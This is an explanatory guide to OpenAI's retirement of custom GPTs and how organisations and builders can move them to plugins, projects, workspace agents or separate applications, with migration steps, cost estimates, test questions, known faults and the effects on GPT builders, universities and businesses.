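The closest is ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI introduced on 9 July. Work researches a subject, uses connected apps and files, and produces finished documents, spreadsheets and presentations. The user can follow its progress, change its direction and approve important actions. Work can also run tasks on a schedule. OpenAI offered it to Plus and Pro subscribers as well as organisations, so it reached many people who could not use workspace agents. In Enterprise and Edu workspaces, Work was due to turn on automatically after a two-week preview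 unless an administrator opted out. Workspace agents were initially off by default in Enterprise workspaces.

Work was at first less useful for teams because each scheduled task belonged to one person. On 25 August, OpenAI let people share these tasks and set them to start when a Gmail message arrived, someone posted in a Slack channel or a GitHub pull request (a proposed code change) was updated. But each recipient got an independent copy. If the sales manager shared the Friday report with five colleagues and then found a mistake in its instructions, all six copies would need correcting. With a workspace agent, the manager could fix the mistake once for everyone.

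Team tasks, introduced on 29 September, removed much of that advantage because colleagues can maintain a single task together. Colleagues can also run the task through a shared connection, which carries the same risk as an agent-owned account.

Smaller companies can use team tasks too. Releasebot's *ChatGPT Business Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of OpenAI's notices, lists them for the Business plan under the same September date. But Releasebot first recorded the entry on 20 October, so Business customers may have heard about the feature several weeks after Enterprise customers.

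Workspace agents still have some features of their own. A team can give an agent its own name in Slack, list it in the shared directory and let the company's software start it through an API. These features matter for an agent like the software-request reviewer, which many employees need to find and use. For a weekly report that six people read, a team task is probably enough.

Dots, the personal assistants that OpenAI also introduced on 29 September, overlap with workspace agents in a different way. A dot's owner gives it a goal and decides what it may do without asking. Dots were first available to adults on eligible Pro and Business Premium plans, and Enterprise had a test version that was off by default. In late October, OpenAI began letting some American Pro subscribers exchange text messages with their dots.

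A dot can do the same kind of unattended work as a workspace agent, but only for its owner. A sales manager might ask one to watch for unusual orders and text them about anything urgent. If the manager left the company, their colleagues would need another way to get those warnings.

Space, which OpenAI launched on the same day as dots, overlaps the least. People use this part of ChatGPT to keep and share files, presentations and Pages, which are documents that several people can edit with ChatGPT's help. Space does not carry out recurring work, but a team can store the results there. The sales team could keep its Friday reports in Space and comment on them, while an agent or team task produced each new one.

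Teams in ChatGPT can now share material in Space, plugins containing instructions and tools, and scheduled tasks. Together, these cover much of what a workspace agent combines in one product. A company can choose only the parts it needs, but must then check permissions in several places instead of one. For example, sharing a plugin does not share access to the accounts it uses.

### Why OpenAI chose plugins

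OpenAI has explained the change only briefly. Its retirement FAQ recommends plugins because they combine a creator's instructions with the apps and data a job requires. This is a weak reason to retire GPTs, which could already combine instructions, reference files and apps. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI stopped presenting workspace agents as the next step for GPTs.

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), a summary of its 29 September developer conference, presents plugins as the way to customise ChatGPT and separately describes agents that can "take on ongoing responsibilities." Under this wider plan, customising ChatGPT and delegating work to it are separate jobs, and most GPTs belong to the first. OpenAI also said it wanted developers to launch products directly inside ChatGPT, which had 1.2 billion weekly users. The recap does not discuss what went wrong with the April conversion.

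THE Journal interprets the change as a move away from maintaining many separate versions of ChatGPT and toward writing a set of instructions once and using it in both ChatGPT and Codex. The design of plugins fits this interpretation well. If a company has ten GPTs that all include its writing rules, someone has to update all ten when a rule changes, whereas they could make the change once in a shared skill.

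Comms With AI's *Custom GPTs and Gems to Skills* reports that Google will start retiring Gems, its equivalent of custom GPTs, in March 2027. Since OpenAI and Google are withdrawing similar products within months of each other, a general move towards reusable skills is a more likely explanation than a problem with workspace agents alone, though the two companies could have different reasons.

Agents would also have been a poor replacement for some GPTs. They require an organisation's account, so OpenAI would have had to open them to individual users or find those users another replacement. Many GPTs also do simple jobs that don't need an agent. OpenAI has not said that either problem influenced its decision, but both existed when it made the April promise.

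### Whether agents succeeded GPTs

OpenAI's description of agents as "an evolution of GPTs" was fair for some recurring work, such as the Friday sales report.

Workspace agents did not become the standard replacement for existing GPTs. VentureBeat had reported in April that organisations would have to convert their GPTs into workspace agents, but OpenAI's migration produces a plugin, even for a company that already uses agents. A company that also wants an agent has to build it separately.

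Agents also did not replace GPTs for people who used them on personal accounts, such as a teacher's students. Plugins are closer to a successor for these users because OpenAI offers plugins on personal plans too, although access to a particular plugin can depend on the plan, the region and how its creator shares it.

OpenAI still offers workspace agents on the Business, Enterprise and Edu plans, so they will outlast GPTs in most accounts. But their place in ChatGPT is less secure than it looked in April. A company choosing a tool for a new recurring task now has to compare workspace agents with team tasks, which OpenAI launched less than three weeks after announcing the retirement of GPTs.

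## Moving an existing GPT

Owners of custom GPTs have until 11 December 2026, the standard retirement date, to move them, unless their workspace has a later date. OpenAI's migration command copies a GPT's main contents into a plugin. Januschewsky argues that this step is quick and that most of the work is replacing what the command does not copy.

The safest order is to list the GPTs, save their contents, finish any edits, choose a destination for each one, migrate, test, share the replacement and tell its users.

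### List the GPTs in use

The list should give each GPT's owner and purpose, the people who rely on it, and any apps or custom actions it uses. Analytics in Enterprise and Edu workspaces show how much people use GPTs. According to OpenAI, only a workspace Owner can retrieve the full inventory for migrating many GPTs at once, so a department with 30 GPTs to move should involve an Owner early.

A rarely used GPT can still be important. One that helps prepare the annual budget may look abandoned for ten months of the year, so it is worth asking the owner before deciding not to move it. GPTs marked "unassigned" also need attention, because their owners have left the organisation and perhaps nobody else is planning to move them.

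Either the creator of an individual GPT or a workspace administrator can migrate it. People who only use someone else's GPT can't migrate it, so they have to ask the creator whether a replacement is coming and whether they will be able to use it (Blanco, 2026, *Retiro de GPT personalizados*, a guide in Spanish).

### Save the contents and finish edits

Every GPT is worth saving, including those that nobody plans to keep. According to Januschewsky, OpenAI's FAQ doesn't mention any way to export the instructions and files of an unmigrated GPT after the retirement date. Vickey, who has made hundreds of GPTs, is saving the contents of each one to a Google Drive folder and then deciding whether to turn the useful part into a skill. Saving first makes sense with little time left, because a GPT can be copied in minutes, while the decision about what to do with it may require a meeting.

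The University of Illinois' *Illinois ChatGPT EDU Setup*, a guide to moving GPTs between accounts, shows which fields to copy:

- the name, description and instructions;
- the conversation starters;
- the knowledge files;
- the recommended model, capabilities and actions.

For a custom action, the owner should also save the schema (the description of the requests the action can send) and note how the action signs in. Passwords and keys belong in the company's password manager, not in the same document.

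ChatGPT automatically saves an owner's edits to a GPT as a draft, but the migration copies only the last published version. If an owner corrected a spending limit but never selected Update, the migration would copy the old limit into the plugin. Selecting Update publishes the correction to the GPT's existing users without making the GPT public.

The original GPT becomes read-only after migration, though people can keep using it until it is retired. If the owner wants to add a notice to its description that a replacement is coming, they have to do so before migrating.

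### Choose a destination

A plugin is the usual choice for guidance that several people need during their own conversations, such as a style guide or travel-expenses rules. It also suits an individual who wants to use the same method in many conversations. OpenAI offers separate skills mainly to organisations, but the plugin directory is open to every plan, so someone with a personal account would normally keep the skill inside a plugin.

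A project keeps related ChatGPT conversations together with their own files and instructions, which suits one person's continuing work. A consultant who has a GPT for a single client and replaces its files every week could paste the GPT's instructions into a project and upload the current files, without maintaining a plugin. If the consultant later wanted to use the same method for ten clients, a plugin would avoid the need to copy it into ten projects.

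A workspace agent suits recurring work that has to run when nobody is present, though the owner has to build it separately.

A GPT that serves outside customers may need to be replaced with a separately built application. Customers can use a GPT only inside ChatGPT, after signing in, and OpenAI tells companies to use its API to put an assistant in their own website or product. The company then has to pay for development and each use, and it becomes responsible for privacy and abuse. Developers who reuse old code also need to check which model it calls because, according to Blanco, OpenAI will also stop accepting API requests for several older models, including GPT-5 and o3, on 11 December. Migrating a GPT will not update an application that still calls one of these models.

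A public plugin is a cheaper alternative if the customers already use ChatGPT. But it has to pass OpenAI's review, and each customer has to find and install it. A shop that wants to answer questions from anyone who visits its website would still need an application.

### An inventory of 40 GPTs

Suppose a company finds 40 GPTs in its Enterprise workspace. The hours below are rough assumptions that the company should replace with its own estimates. A working day is eight hours.

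| Group | Destination | Work | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 unused | None | Save the contents, confirm with the owner and let the GPT retire | 3 (10 minutes each) |
| 12 with only instructions and files | Plugin, or a project if only one person uses it | Migrate or copy, test, share and tell users | 24 (2 hours each) |
| 4 with custom actions | Plugin with an MCP connection | Migrate the instructions and files, then have a developer replace the action | 96 (3 days each) |
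| 4 producing recurring reports | Workspace agent | Migrate the instructions into a skill, then build and test the agent | 32 (1 day each) |
| 2 serving the public | Separately built application | Design, build, secure and host it | 160 (10 days each) |
| Total | | | 315 |

The first two groups contain 30 of the 40 GPTs but account for less than 9% of the work, while the two public GPTs account for about half. Counting finished GPTs can therefore greatly overstate progress.

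The company can't do 315 hours of work in the few days before 11 December, but it doesn't need to. Saving all 40 GPTs at 10 minutes each takes 6 hours 40 minutes. Recording test answers from the 22 that people use, at 20 minutes each, takes another 7 hours 20 minutes. One person could do both in about two working days. The company should then migrate the 12 simple GPTs and copy the instructions and files of the other ten into plugins while the command is available.

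After that, the developers can work from saved material, though people may have to manage without some GPTs for a few weeks. For example, an employee who books rooms through a GPT could use the booking system directly. The company should start with the GPTs that do things people can't easily do another way, even if few people use them.

### Run the migration

The owner should first check that they are in the account or workspace where they made the GPT. They then open their list of GPTs and select the command to migrate it to a plugin. Blanco adds that OpenAI gives accounts access to the command at different times, so its absence doesn't necessarily mean something is wrong. An owner who still can't see it shortly before the deadline can build a plugin from the saved contents instead.

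To create a plugin, users install Plugin Creator from the plugin directory, mention it in a conversation and describe the plugin they want. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* gives the example of a plugin that collects progress from Slack and the project-tracking service Linear, then uses a template to draft a weekly update.

Januschewsky has compiled what OpenAI's FAQ says about each part of a GPT:

| Part of the GPT | What happens to it |
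|---|---|
| Instructions | They become a skill in the new plugin. |
| Knowledge files | The command copies them into the plugin's reference files. |
| Connected apps | The command adds them to the plugin. |
| Custom actions | They don't move. |
| Chosen model | It doesn't move. In Enterprise, the workspace's model settings apply. |
| Unpublished drafts | They don't move. |
| Sharing settings and public link | They don't move. The plugin starts private. |
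| Past conversations | They stay in each user's history, even after the GPT retires. |
| Name, picture, conversation starters and capability switches | The FAQ doesn't say. The owner should check them against the saved copy. |

The instructions may need editing even if they were copied over in full. A GPT applies its instructions to every conversation, whereas ChatGPT uses an installed plugin when it judges the plugin relevant or when the user mentions it with @. An instruction such as "always ask for the travel dates first" therefore has no effect if ChatGPT answers without the plugin. The skill should include a description of when it applies, such as "use this for any question about hotels, meals or transport on a work trip."

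Personal settings may also affect the answers, because an ordinary conversation, unlike a GPT, can use saved memory and the user's custom instructions. If an employee has told ChatGPT to keep every answer to one sentence, it may shorten the plugin's explanation of the expenses policy.

### Replace a custom action with an MCP connection

Digital Matters' *Custom GPT Retirement on December 11* (2026) advises organisations to start early on GPTs with custom actions, because replacing an action requires a developer and, under OpenAI's current guidance, usually an MCP server.

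Suppose one of the four GPTs books meeting rooms. Its custom action describes two requests that the company's booking system accepts, one to list free rooms and one to reserve a room. When an employee asks for a room on Tuesday, ChatGPT writes a request in the right format and sends it directly to the booking system, using a key that the builder supplied.

With MCP, a server sits between ChatGPT and the booking system. The server gives ChatGPT a list of tools, with a description of each tool and the information it requires. When ChatGPT calls a tool, the server sends the booking system the same request as before and returns the answer. The booking system doesn't have to change, but someone has to write the server and keep it running.

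The rebuild has six steps:

1. Look for a suitable app in the plugin directory. If the company uses a common booking service, a ready-made app may remove the need for a server.
2. Write the two tools. The saved schema tells the developer which addresses to use, what information each request needs and what the booking system returns.
3. Choose whose account the server uses. Moving the old key to the server is simple, but the booking system can't then tell employees apart. If each employee signs in, it can record who booked the room and stop people from cancelling each other's meetings.
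4. Put the server online. For plugins in its public directory, OpenAI requires a stable public HTTPS address and Streamable HTTP, a standard way to send MCP messages over the web. A private plugin may have other options, but this is a sensible target. The company could also host the connection on ChatGPT Sites, OpenAI's own hosting service, and give employees access to the site.
5. Ask an administrator for permission to create plugins that use MCP servers, which is off by default in Enterprise, then connect the server and add it to the migrated plugin.
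6. Edit the skill so that it refers to the new tools, then reserve and cancel a test room.

An MCP app that runs on an employee's own computer is quicker to set up, but it works only in the ChatGPT desktop app. Saving the plugin to an account doesn't make its tools available on the web or a phone, so a local app is a poor choice for a booking tool that people use on the way to a meeting.

The workspace's restrictions may need replacing too, because the setting that lets owners limit which web domains actions can contact applies to GPTs. The developer should make sure the server can send only the two booking requests, so that it doesn't give ChatGPT wider access than the old action had.

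### Turn a recurring report into an agent

A GPT's instructions rarely describe everything an employee does before and after using it. Suppose a support manager uses a GPT every Monday to summarise customer complaints. The manager exports the previous week's complaints, deletes the duplicates, uploads the spreadsheet and asks for a summary, then removes customers' names and emails the result to five colleagues. The instructions cover only the summary, so the migration can move only that step.

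The manager can reuse the migrated skill but has to add the rest to the agent:

- a schedule, with exact start and end dates for each week's complaints;
- a connection to the support system, through a service account that can read complaints but not change them;
- a rule for recognising duplicates, such as the same customer reporting the same fault within two days;
- an instruction to leave out customers' names, and to stop if it can't tell whether something is a name;
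- a connection to email, limited to the five colleagues, with approval required at first;
- a rule for weeks when there are no complaints or the support system is unavailable.

The duplicates rule will probably take the longest, because the manager has been using judgement and may never have written the rule down. To check the rule, the manager can run the agent on the complaints from four earlier weeks and compare its summaries with the ones they sent. If the agent counts 31 complaints in a week when the manager counted 26, the five extra complaints should show what the rule is missing.

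If the manager still wants to read the complaints before anyone summarises them, a plugin is enough. They could export the spreadsheet as before and use the plugin in an ordinary conversation, without using the agent's credits or needing another shared account.

### Ask the same ten questions before and after

The owner should test the GPT before it is retired, since they can't collect its answers afterwards. Ten questions are enough for a simple GPT if each one checks something different.

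The table shows a test for the travel-expenses GPT. This version has web search, a calendar app and, among its files, a short script that calculates meal allowances for part days.

| Question | Correct result |
|---|---|
| 1. What is the hotel limit in Berlin? | The figure in the rate table |
| 2. I need a hotel in Paris. | A request for the dates before it gives a limit |
| 3. Can I book a $400 room in Chicago? | The limit, and a referral to the manager because the room exceeds it |
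| 4. What is the hotel limit in Reykjavik? | A statement that the table doesn't cover the city, with no invented figure |
| 5. What can I claim for meals in Berlin if I leave at noon on Monday and return on Wednesday evening? | The amount that the script calculates |
| 6. What is the euro worth in dollars today? | A current rate from the web, with its source |
| 7. Which city am I visiting next week? | The city in the employee's calendar |
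| 8. My manager has agreed to a higher limit. Can I go ahead and book? | A request to get the approval from the manager in writing, as the policy requires |
| 9. Set out three nights in Berlin for my claim form. | The form's headings in the right order |
| 10. What can I spend on dinner in Rome? | The figure in the rate table, even if the employee doesn't mention the plugin |

The owner asks the GPT each question in a new conversation and saves the answers. Asking each question twice shows how much the GPT's answers vary even without migration. After migrating, the owner asks the plugin the same questions, mentioning it with @ in the first nine. The wording will vary, so the comparison should cover facts, sources and whether the plugin asked a question or referred the user elsewhere when it should have.

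Suppose the GPT answers all ten questions correctly and the plugin answers eight. The plugin fails question 5 because standard chat can read a script in a plugin but can't run it. The owner can replace the script with a written allowance rule in the skill, such as "pay half the daily rate for a day that starts or ends after noon," or check whether the script runs in ChatGPT Work. The plugin fails question 10 because ChatGPT gives general advice about restaurants in Rome without using it. The owner can state more clearly when the skill applies, or tell employees to type @ and the plugin's name.

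They should then repeat all ten questions. If the problem is a knowledge file with important images, OpenAI's *Troubleshooting GPTs* suggests adding text that describes the images. That advice is for GPTs, but it should help with plugin files too.

A colleague should also try question 1 from their own account to check that they can use the plugin's files, and question 7 to check that they can connect their own calendar. Users need somewhere to report mistakes even if the agent gets a perfect score.

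### Share the plugin and tell its users

People who used the GPT don't get the plugin automatically. Depending on their permissions, the owner can share it with named people or groups, with anyone in the workspace who has the link, or through the workspace directory. Each recipient then has to install it and connect their own accounts for any apps that require it.

An administrator can save them the first step by having a plugin installed automatically for everyone eligible or, where the workspace has role-based controls, for a single role. Installing for everyone suits the expenses plugin, since all staff travel at some point. A plugin for six lawyers is better shared by invitation, so that it doesn't come up in other people's conversations.

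Only the creator and workspace owners or administrators with the right permissions can edit a workspace plugin. Sharing a plugin doesn't let colleagues edit it. If colleagues helped maintain the GPT, the company needs to agree on who will now make their changes.

The message to users should be short and practical. For the travel plugin, it might say:

> The Travel Expenses GPT stops working on 11 December. Please install the Travel Expenses plugin from our workspace directory, then type @ and its name when you ask a question. You may need to connect your calendar again. Your old conversations will stay in your ChatGPT history. If the plugin and the GPT give you different answers, send both to the finance team.

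The workspace agent should launch while the GPT still works. Employees can then compare the two, and the finance team may hear about problems that the ten questions missed.

### Known faults and limits

The restriction on scripts can surprise owners of GPTs that did calculations or produced files. Januschewsky reports that it applies to standard chat, including its Instant mode. The plugin may look complete because it includes the script and ChatGPT can describe what the script does, so the problem will appear only when someone asks a question that needs the script's result.

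Some users also report difficulty removing content from a plugin. A thread on OpenAI's community forum titled "Plugin Creator has no way to delete a skill or file" had three replies by 16 November 2026. This could matter if a migrated GPT contained a confidential file or an old price list that ChatGPT might still use. The safest precaution is to remove such files from the GPT and select Update before migrating. If the plugin already contains one, the owner should keep that plugin private and build a clean one from the saved contents.

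Two other threads, both from 17 November, report errors when deleting a whole plugin. In one, ChatGPT blocked the deletion on the grounds that the plugin was enabled, although the user had disabled it. An administrator in this position can at least leave the plugin disabled so that nobody uses it.

Other reports involve files and MCP connections. An Enterprise user complained on 12 November that plugins made from GPTs have no guaranteed way to make their files available to the code that needs them. Another thread is about a scan of an MCP server's tools that never finished, which could prevent a rebuilt custom action from working. None of these threads had more than four replies, so they are weak evidence of how common the faults are, but they are still good reasons to test file-based answers and MCP tools before telling users to switch.

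Access has attracted far more discussion. A thread about who will be able to use migrated GPTs grew from 44 replies in mid-October to 112 by 18 November. Some people may have replied more than once, but the interest makes sense because every migrated GPT loses its sharing settings.

Before reporting a fault, owners should check whether it is a planned restriction. OpenAI says that people can't edit a GPT after migrating it or create new ones in affected Enterprise workspaces, and changing permissions won't lift these restrictions. If an unmigrated GPT suddenly stops working before its retirement date, that is a real fault, and support will need the GPT's link, whether it uses apps or actions, how many people have the problem and whether it began after a recent change.

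## Effects on GPT builders, the GPT Store and institutions

OpenAI opened the GPT Store, a public directory of custom GPTs, in January 2024. It said at the time that people had created more than 3 million GPTs since the product launched two months earlier. A third-party estimate soon afterwards put the number active in the store at about 159,000, roughly 5% of the total.

The 3 million figure includes private GPTs and experiments that their makers never opened again. The 159,000 figure covers GPTs that strangers could find in the store, so it leaves out any shared only by link or within a company. Neither figure shows how many GPTs people used regularly, and both are nearly three years old. Coursera cites a 2025 study of 14,904 custom GPTs, but that is only the number the researchers examined.

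Use inside organisations is better documented. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that about a fifth of messages in Enterprise workspaces went through a custom GPT or a project, and that the Spanish bank BBVA regularly used more than 4,000 GPTs. The first figure overstates the share at risk because it includes projects, which are staying, and BBVA is one large customer that OpenAI chose as an example. At two hours for each simple GPT, moving 4,000 of them would take 8,000 hours, or more than four people working full-time for a year. A few organisations therefore have a lot to move, even though most of the 3 million GPTs may never be missed.

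### People who made GPTs for themselves

People who build GPTs for their own use may well be the largest group. In *GPTs updates. What can we expect in the future?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum from 2025 or earlier, one member wrote that people loved building GPTs for themselves but seldom used anyone else's. That is one person's impression, but it fits the gap between the number of GPTs created and the number in the store.

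A user in an older thread, *Are Custom GPTs replacing Plugins?*, had made a typical personal GPT. It held the details of their desktop computer and its software, so they didn't have to explain every time that the machine ran Linux. They had also given it access to the computer's command line.

A plugin suits most of this. The instructions would go into a skill and the computer's details into a reference file, and ChatGPT could use both in any conversation about a fault. The command-line access would need a new MCP connection. A local connection works only in the desktop app, but that is a small drawback when the questions are about the desktop computer. A workspace agent would add little because the user only wants help on request, and they would have to pay for two Business seats to use one.

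Personal builders lose a separate assistant that has no other information about them. A novelist might keep a GPT as a blunt critic because it can't access their earlier chats. To get the same effect from a plugin, the novelist would have to turn off ChatGPT's saved memory, which would also remove it from their other conversations.

### Builders who shared GPTs by public link

People who shared GPTs outside an organisation lose more. OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs* describes an "Anyone with the link" setting that lets a builder share a GPT with outsiders without listing it in the store. The options OpenAI lists for plugins don't include such a setting.

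| Intended users | Custom GPT | Plugin | Workspace agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The builder alone | Yes | Yes | Yes, in an organisation's workspace |
| Named colleagues | Yes, up to 100 people or groups | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone in the workspace | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outsiders who have a link | Yes, where the account allows it | No listed option | No |
| The general public | Through the GPT Store | Through the public directory, after review | No |

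For example, the secretary of a local history society might make a GPT that helps its 30 members read old parish records, and email the link to new members. The members have personal ChatGPT accounts but no shared workspace, so the secretary can't invite them to a plugin or an agent.

The secretary could apply to list a plugin in the public directory, but that takes more work than sharing a link. OpenAI's *Submit plugins* tells builders to verify their own identity, or their company's if they publish under its name, and reviewers may reject a submission if the name doesn't match. OpenAI also tells builders to submit a plugin only if they want it publicly available in the countries they select. To reach 30 people, the secretary would therefore have to offer the plugin to everyone in at least one country.

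If a GPT has a custom action, it is safer for the builder to finish the MCP server before publishing the plugin, even if users have to wait. OpenAI doesn't currently let builders add an MCP server to an existing plugin that contains only skills. A builder who publishes the instructions now and rebuilds the action in January might therefore have to submit a second plugin and ask everyone to switch again.

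The simplest alternative is to send people the instructions and files so they can set up their own plugin or project. This should work for the history society, but it creates 30 separate copies, and the secretary can't correct them all when a link to the archive changes. It also reveals the instructions, which users of a public GPT can't open.

Builders may have trouble telling their users about the change, since they usually don't know who has opened a public link. OpenAI warned in September that access to a public GPT does not guarantee access to its replacement plugin. A notice added to the GPT's description before migration may be the only way to reach everyone.

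### Businesses that sold access or services

Some businesses charged customers to use a GPT, while others charged clients to build one. The retirement is harder on those that sold access.

FormWise, which sells a rival tool, argues that workspace agents end the resale business because builders can't put an agent under their own brand or on their own website, and every client needs a paid ChatGPT seat. The first limit applies equally to GPTs, which also ran only inside ChatGPT. The seat requirement is new, since customers didn't need a paid seat to use a GPT.

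A public plugin could be a partial replacement. If a tax adviser's plugin connects to the firm's own MCP server, the server can ask customers to sign in and check that they have paid before it answers. The adviser should first check OpenAI's rules on payments. If the product was only a set of instructions, there is no server to control access, and the adviser would probably do better to build a separate application. In early October a forum user asked how others were making money from plugins after the migration. By 7 October the question had 79 views and no replies.

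Businesses that build for clients have better options. A consultant can build an agent in the client's own workspace, where the client pays for its runs. OpenAI also lets workspace administrators import a catalogue of plugins from a public or private repository on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, and ChatGPT checks the repository for updates every day. A consultant with 12 clients could correct one set of instructions and have the change reach all 12, instead of correcting a separate copy of a GPT for each client. The clients would have to trust the consultant's future edits as well as the version they first approved, so they and the consultant should agree on who tests each update.

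### Universities

Universities have dealt with discontinued OpenAI products before. MIT Sloan, the business school of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, keeps an archived guide to OpenAI's first-generation plugins, with a note directing readers to its newer guide to custom GPTs, which are now being discontinued too.

In a university's Edu workspace, plugins can do much of what course GPTs did. A lecturer could put the reading list and marking criteria into a plugin, and an administrator could have it installed automatically for a particular role. However, OpenAI names only Business and Enterprise when it describes sharing within a workspace, although it covers role controls for Edu on the same page. A lecturer should therefore share a test plugin with one student account before planning a course around it.

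Workspace agents are more useful for universities' administrative work than for teaching. An agent could collect late-coursework requests each morning and draft replies for the department office. Using one as a tutor could be expensive if the university's contract charges for agent runs. If 300 students each asked ten questions in a term and every run used five credits, the total would be 15,000 credits, or about $600 at 4 cents a credit.

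A syllabus link that any student can open, including students at other universities with only free accounts, is harder to replace. So is a conversation in which the tutor's rules always apply. For example, a lecturer may have told a GPT to give hints and never full solutions. Students could always get around this by opening an ordinary chat, but inside the GPT they knew which rules applied. With a plugin, a student who forgets to mention the plugin may accidentally get the full solution.

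Campus Technology's *OpenAI Discontinuing Custom GPTs and Moving to Plugin Architecture* (2026) advises organisations to test what they migrate, partly because sharing settings don't carry over. In a university, that could mean replacing links on dozens of course pages. The 11 December date is also poorly timed, close to end-of-term exams at many American universities. According to Comms With AI, the later date of 28 February 2027 applies to FedRAMP workspaces and to Enterprise workspaces with an approved deferral. A university on the Edu plan shouldn't assume it has until then unless its own notice gives that date.

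### Builders' objections and OpenAI's case

OpenAI's main argument for plugins is that they put instructions, files and apps into one package. This has some merit for builders who had to choose between apps and actions in a GPT, because a plugin can include both a ready-made app and a custom connection. But builders on OpenAI's forum have mostly objected to other things.

Access has drawn the most discussion. The long thread about who can use migrated GPTs had one reply per 67 views up to mid-October and one per 20 in the following month. One likely explanation is that a fairly small group kept returning to argue, so replies probably grew faster than concern did.

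The objection is still a good one, and having a single package doesn't answer it. OpenAI already lets colleagues share plugins by link within a workspace, so plugin design doesn't seem to prevent public links. There is a reasonable safety argument for restricting public links to a plugin that connects to someone's email, but it is much weaker for one that contains only a guide to reading parish records.

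Other builders complain that they have lost control. A thread about control and customisation had eight replies by 15 October, and the next day another builder described a month of migration work as a dead end. OpenAI's plugins partly address this complaint, because they can include interactive panels and forms that give developers more say over how a product looks and works. But developers have less say over the conversation, because the user's settings can affect the answer and ChatGPT may not use the plugin at all. A company with a booking service may gain from this change, while someone who carefully wrote a tutor's manner of speaking probably loses.

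The third set of complaints is about OpenAI's review of public plugins. In mid-October, two developers reported that they couldn't upload corrected versions after a rejection. Another said the form required them to verify an identity that OpenAI had already verified. In November, a developer objected that OpenAI had rejected a plugin for accepting the names of medicines and medical conditions, although similar plugins were in the directory.

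OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* justify the rules by saying that users expect plugins to be safe and to respect their privacy, while developers expect a fair and transparent process. Checking publishers' identities is a sensible way to stop someone from offering a fake plugin in a bank's name. The complaints are mainly about how fair and transparent the process is for developers. It is unfair if a developer can't submit a correction, even if the original rejection was right.

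At its September developer conference, OpenAI redesigned the submission process to give clearer feedback and said it was improving how ChatGPT ranks and recommends plugins (杨, 2026, *OpenAI ChatGPT 插件扩展升级*). The complaints continued into November, so the redesign did not solve everything, though some may concern older submissions.

The threads can't be used to estimate what share of migrations fail. People tend to visit a support forum when something goes wrong, so builders whose GPTs migrated quickly are less likely to post.

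### The first-generation plugins

OpenAI has asked builders to change formats before, when it moved from plugins to GPTs. Companies including Expedia, Instacart and Kayak built the first plugins, which OpenAI launched in March 2023. On 6 November 2023, the day it introduced GPTs, OpenAI removed plugins from ChatGPT's home screen, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Pissed Off Developers by Phasing Out Plugins for GPTs*. The GPT Store didn't open for another two months. In the forum thread *Are plugins no longer available?*, a developer who made plugins for clients wanted the plugin store to stay open until the new one was ready, so that "our brands & customers are not left in the wind."

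Just before Christmas 2023, OpenAI emailed plugin developers and suggested that they turn their work into GPTs. Logan Kilpatrick, then its head of developer relations, wrote that plugins "aren't going away yet", without giving an end date. OpenAI blocked new conversations with plugins on 19 March 2024, about three months after the email, and ended existing ones on 9 April. GPT owners also have about three months between the September 2026 announcement and the standard retirement date, but they were given a date to plan around.

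OpenAI promised that GPTs would match the features of plugins. Many developers were unconvinced, and Gizmodo quotes one who called plugins "superior to Custom GPTs". Developers had written plugins as software outside ChatGPT, whereas people made GPTs by filling in settings or chatting with a builder tool. Users also lost some choice, because they could switch on several plugins in one conversation, but a GPT came only with the tools its creator had chosen. The new plugins bring back some of that choice.

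Mark Gadala-Maria, co-founder of the marketing tool Post Cheetah, was among those who welcomed the move to GPTs. He told Techopedia that they offered better language understanding and more accurate text. He credited these improvements to newer language models, so they were not a reason to prefer one way of customising ChatGPT over another.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that plugins lacked "product market fit", meaning too few people wanted them in that form. By 2025, the forum member who thought people rarely used each other's GPTs had a similar complaint about the GPT Store, where only a few GPTs had taken off. Low public demand could help explain why OpenAI retired both plugins and GPTs. Companies used GPTs heavily, though, which may be why OpenAI built a command to migrate their contents but no replacement for public links.

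OpenAI handled the 2026 change better in one respect, because plugins reached ChatGPT two months before it announced the retirement. Developers with connections to outside systems are worse off. In 2023, OpenAI told them that setting up a custom action was similar to setting up a plugin, but replacing an action now usually means writing an MCP server. A company that built a plugin in 2023 and turned it into an action in 2024 may now be building its third connection to the same booking system in less than four years.

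### Google's Gems and dependence on one provider

Builders who moved to Google would have faced another retirement, because Google is replacing its Gems with skills. Comms With AI, which checked Google's pages on 4 December, reports that companies will keep Gems until at least 1 March 2027, and education customers until at least 1 June.

Google's plans for Gems have already changed at least twice. Android Authority's *Worried about losing Gemini Gems?* (2026) reported in September that code in Google's app had pointed to a shutdown on 20 October and then on 17 November. On 17 November, Google only moved Gems to the app's settings. The code also suggested that Google might convert Gems into skills automatically, but unreleased code is weak evidence of what a company will do.

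The change may at least make instructions easier to move between assistants. Comms With AI reports that Google and Microsoft both use the SKILL.md format for skills. Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude now accept skill files. MCP is an open standard too, so a company may be able to use one MCP server with several assistants.

Builders still depend on a provider for everything around those files, including accounts, permissions, the directory and the people who find a product there. The history society could move its instructions to another assistant in an afternoon, but all 30 members would have to switch too. A company can switch more easily because it can tell its staff which assistant to use. It should keep the master copy of each skill in its own storage, along with test questions and correct answers, and occasionally test the skills in a second assistant. If the answers are good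 enough, moving will be much less urgent the next time a provider retires a product.
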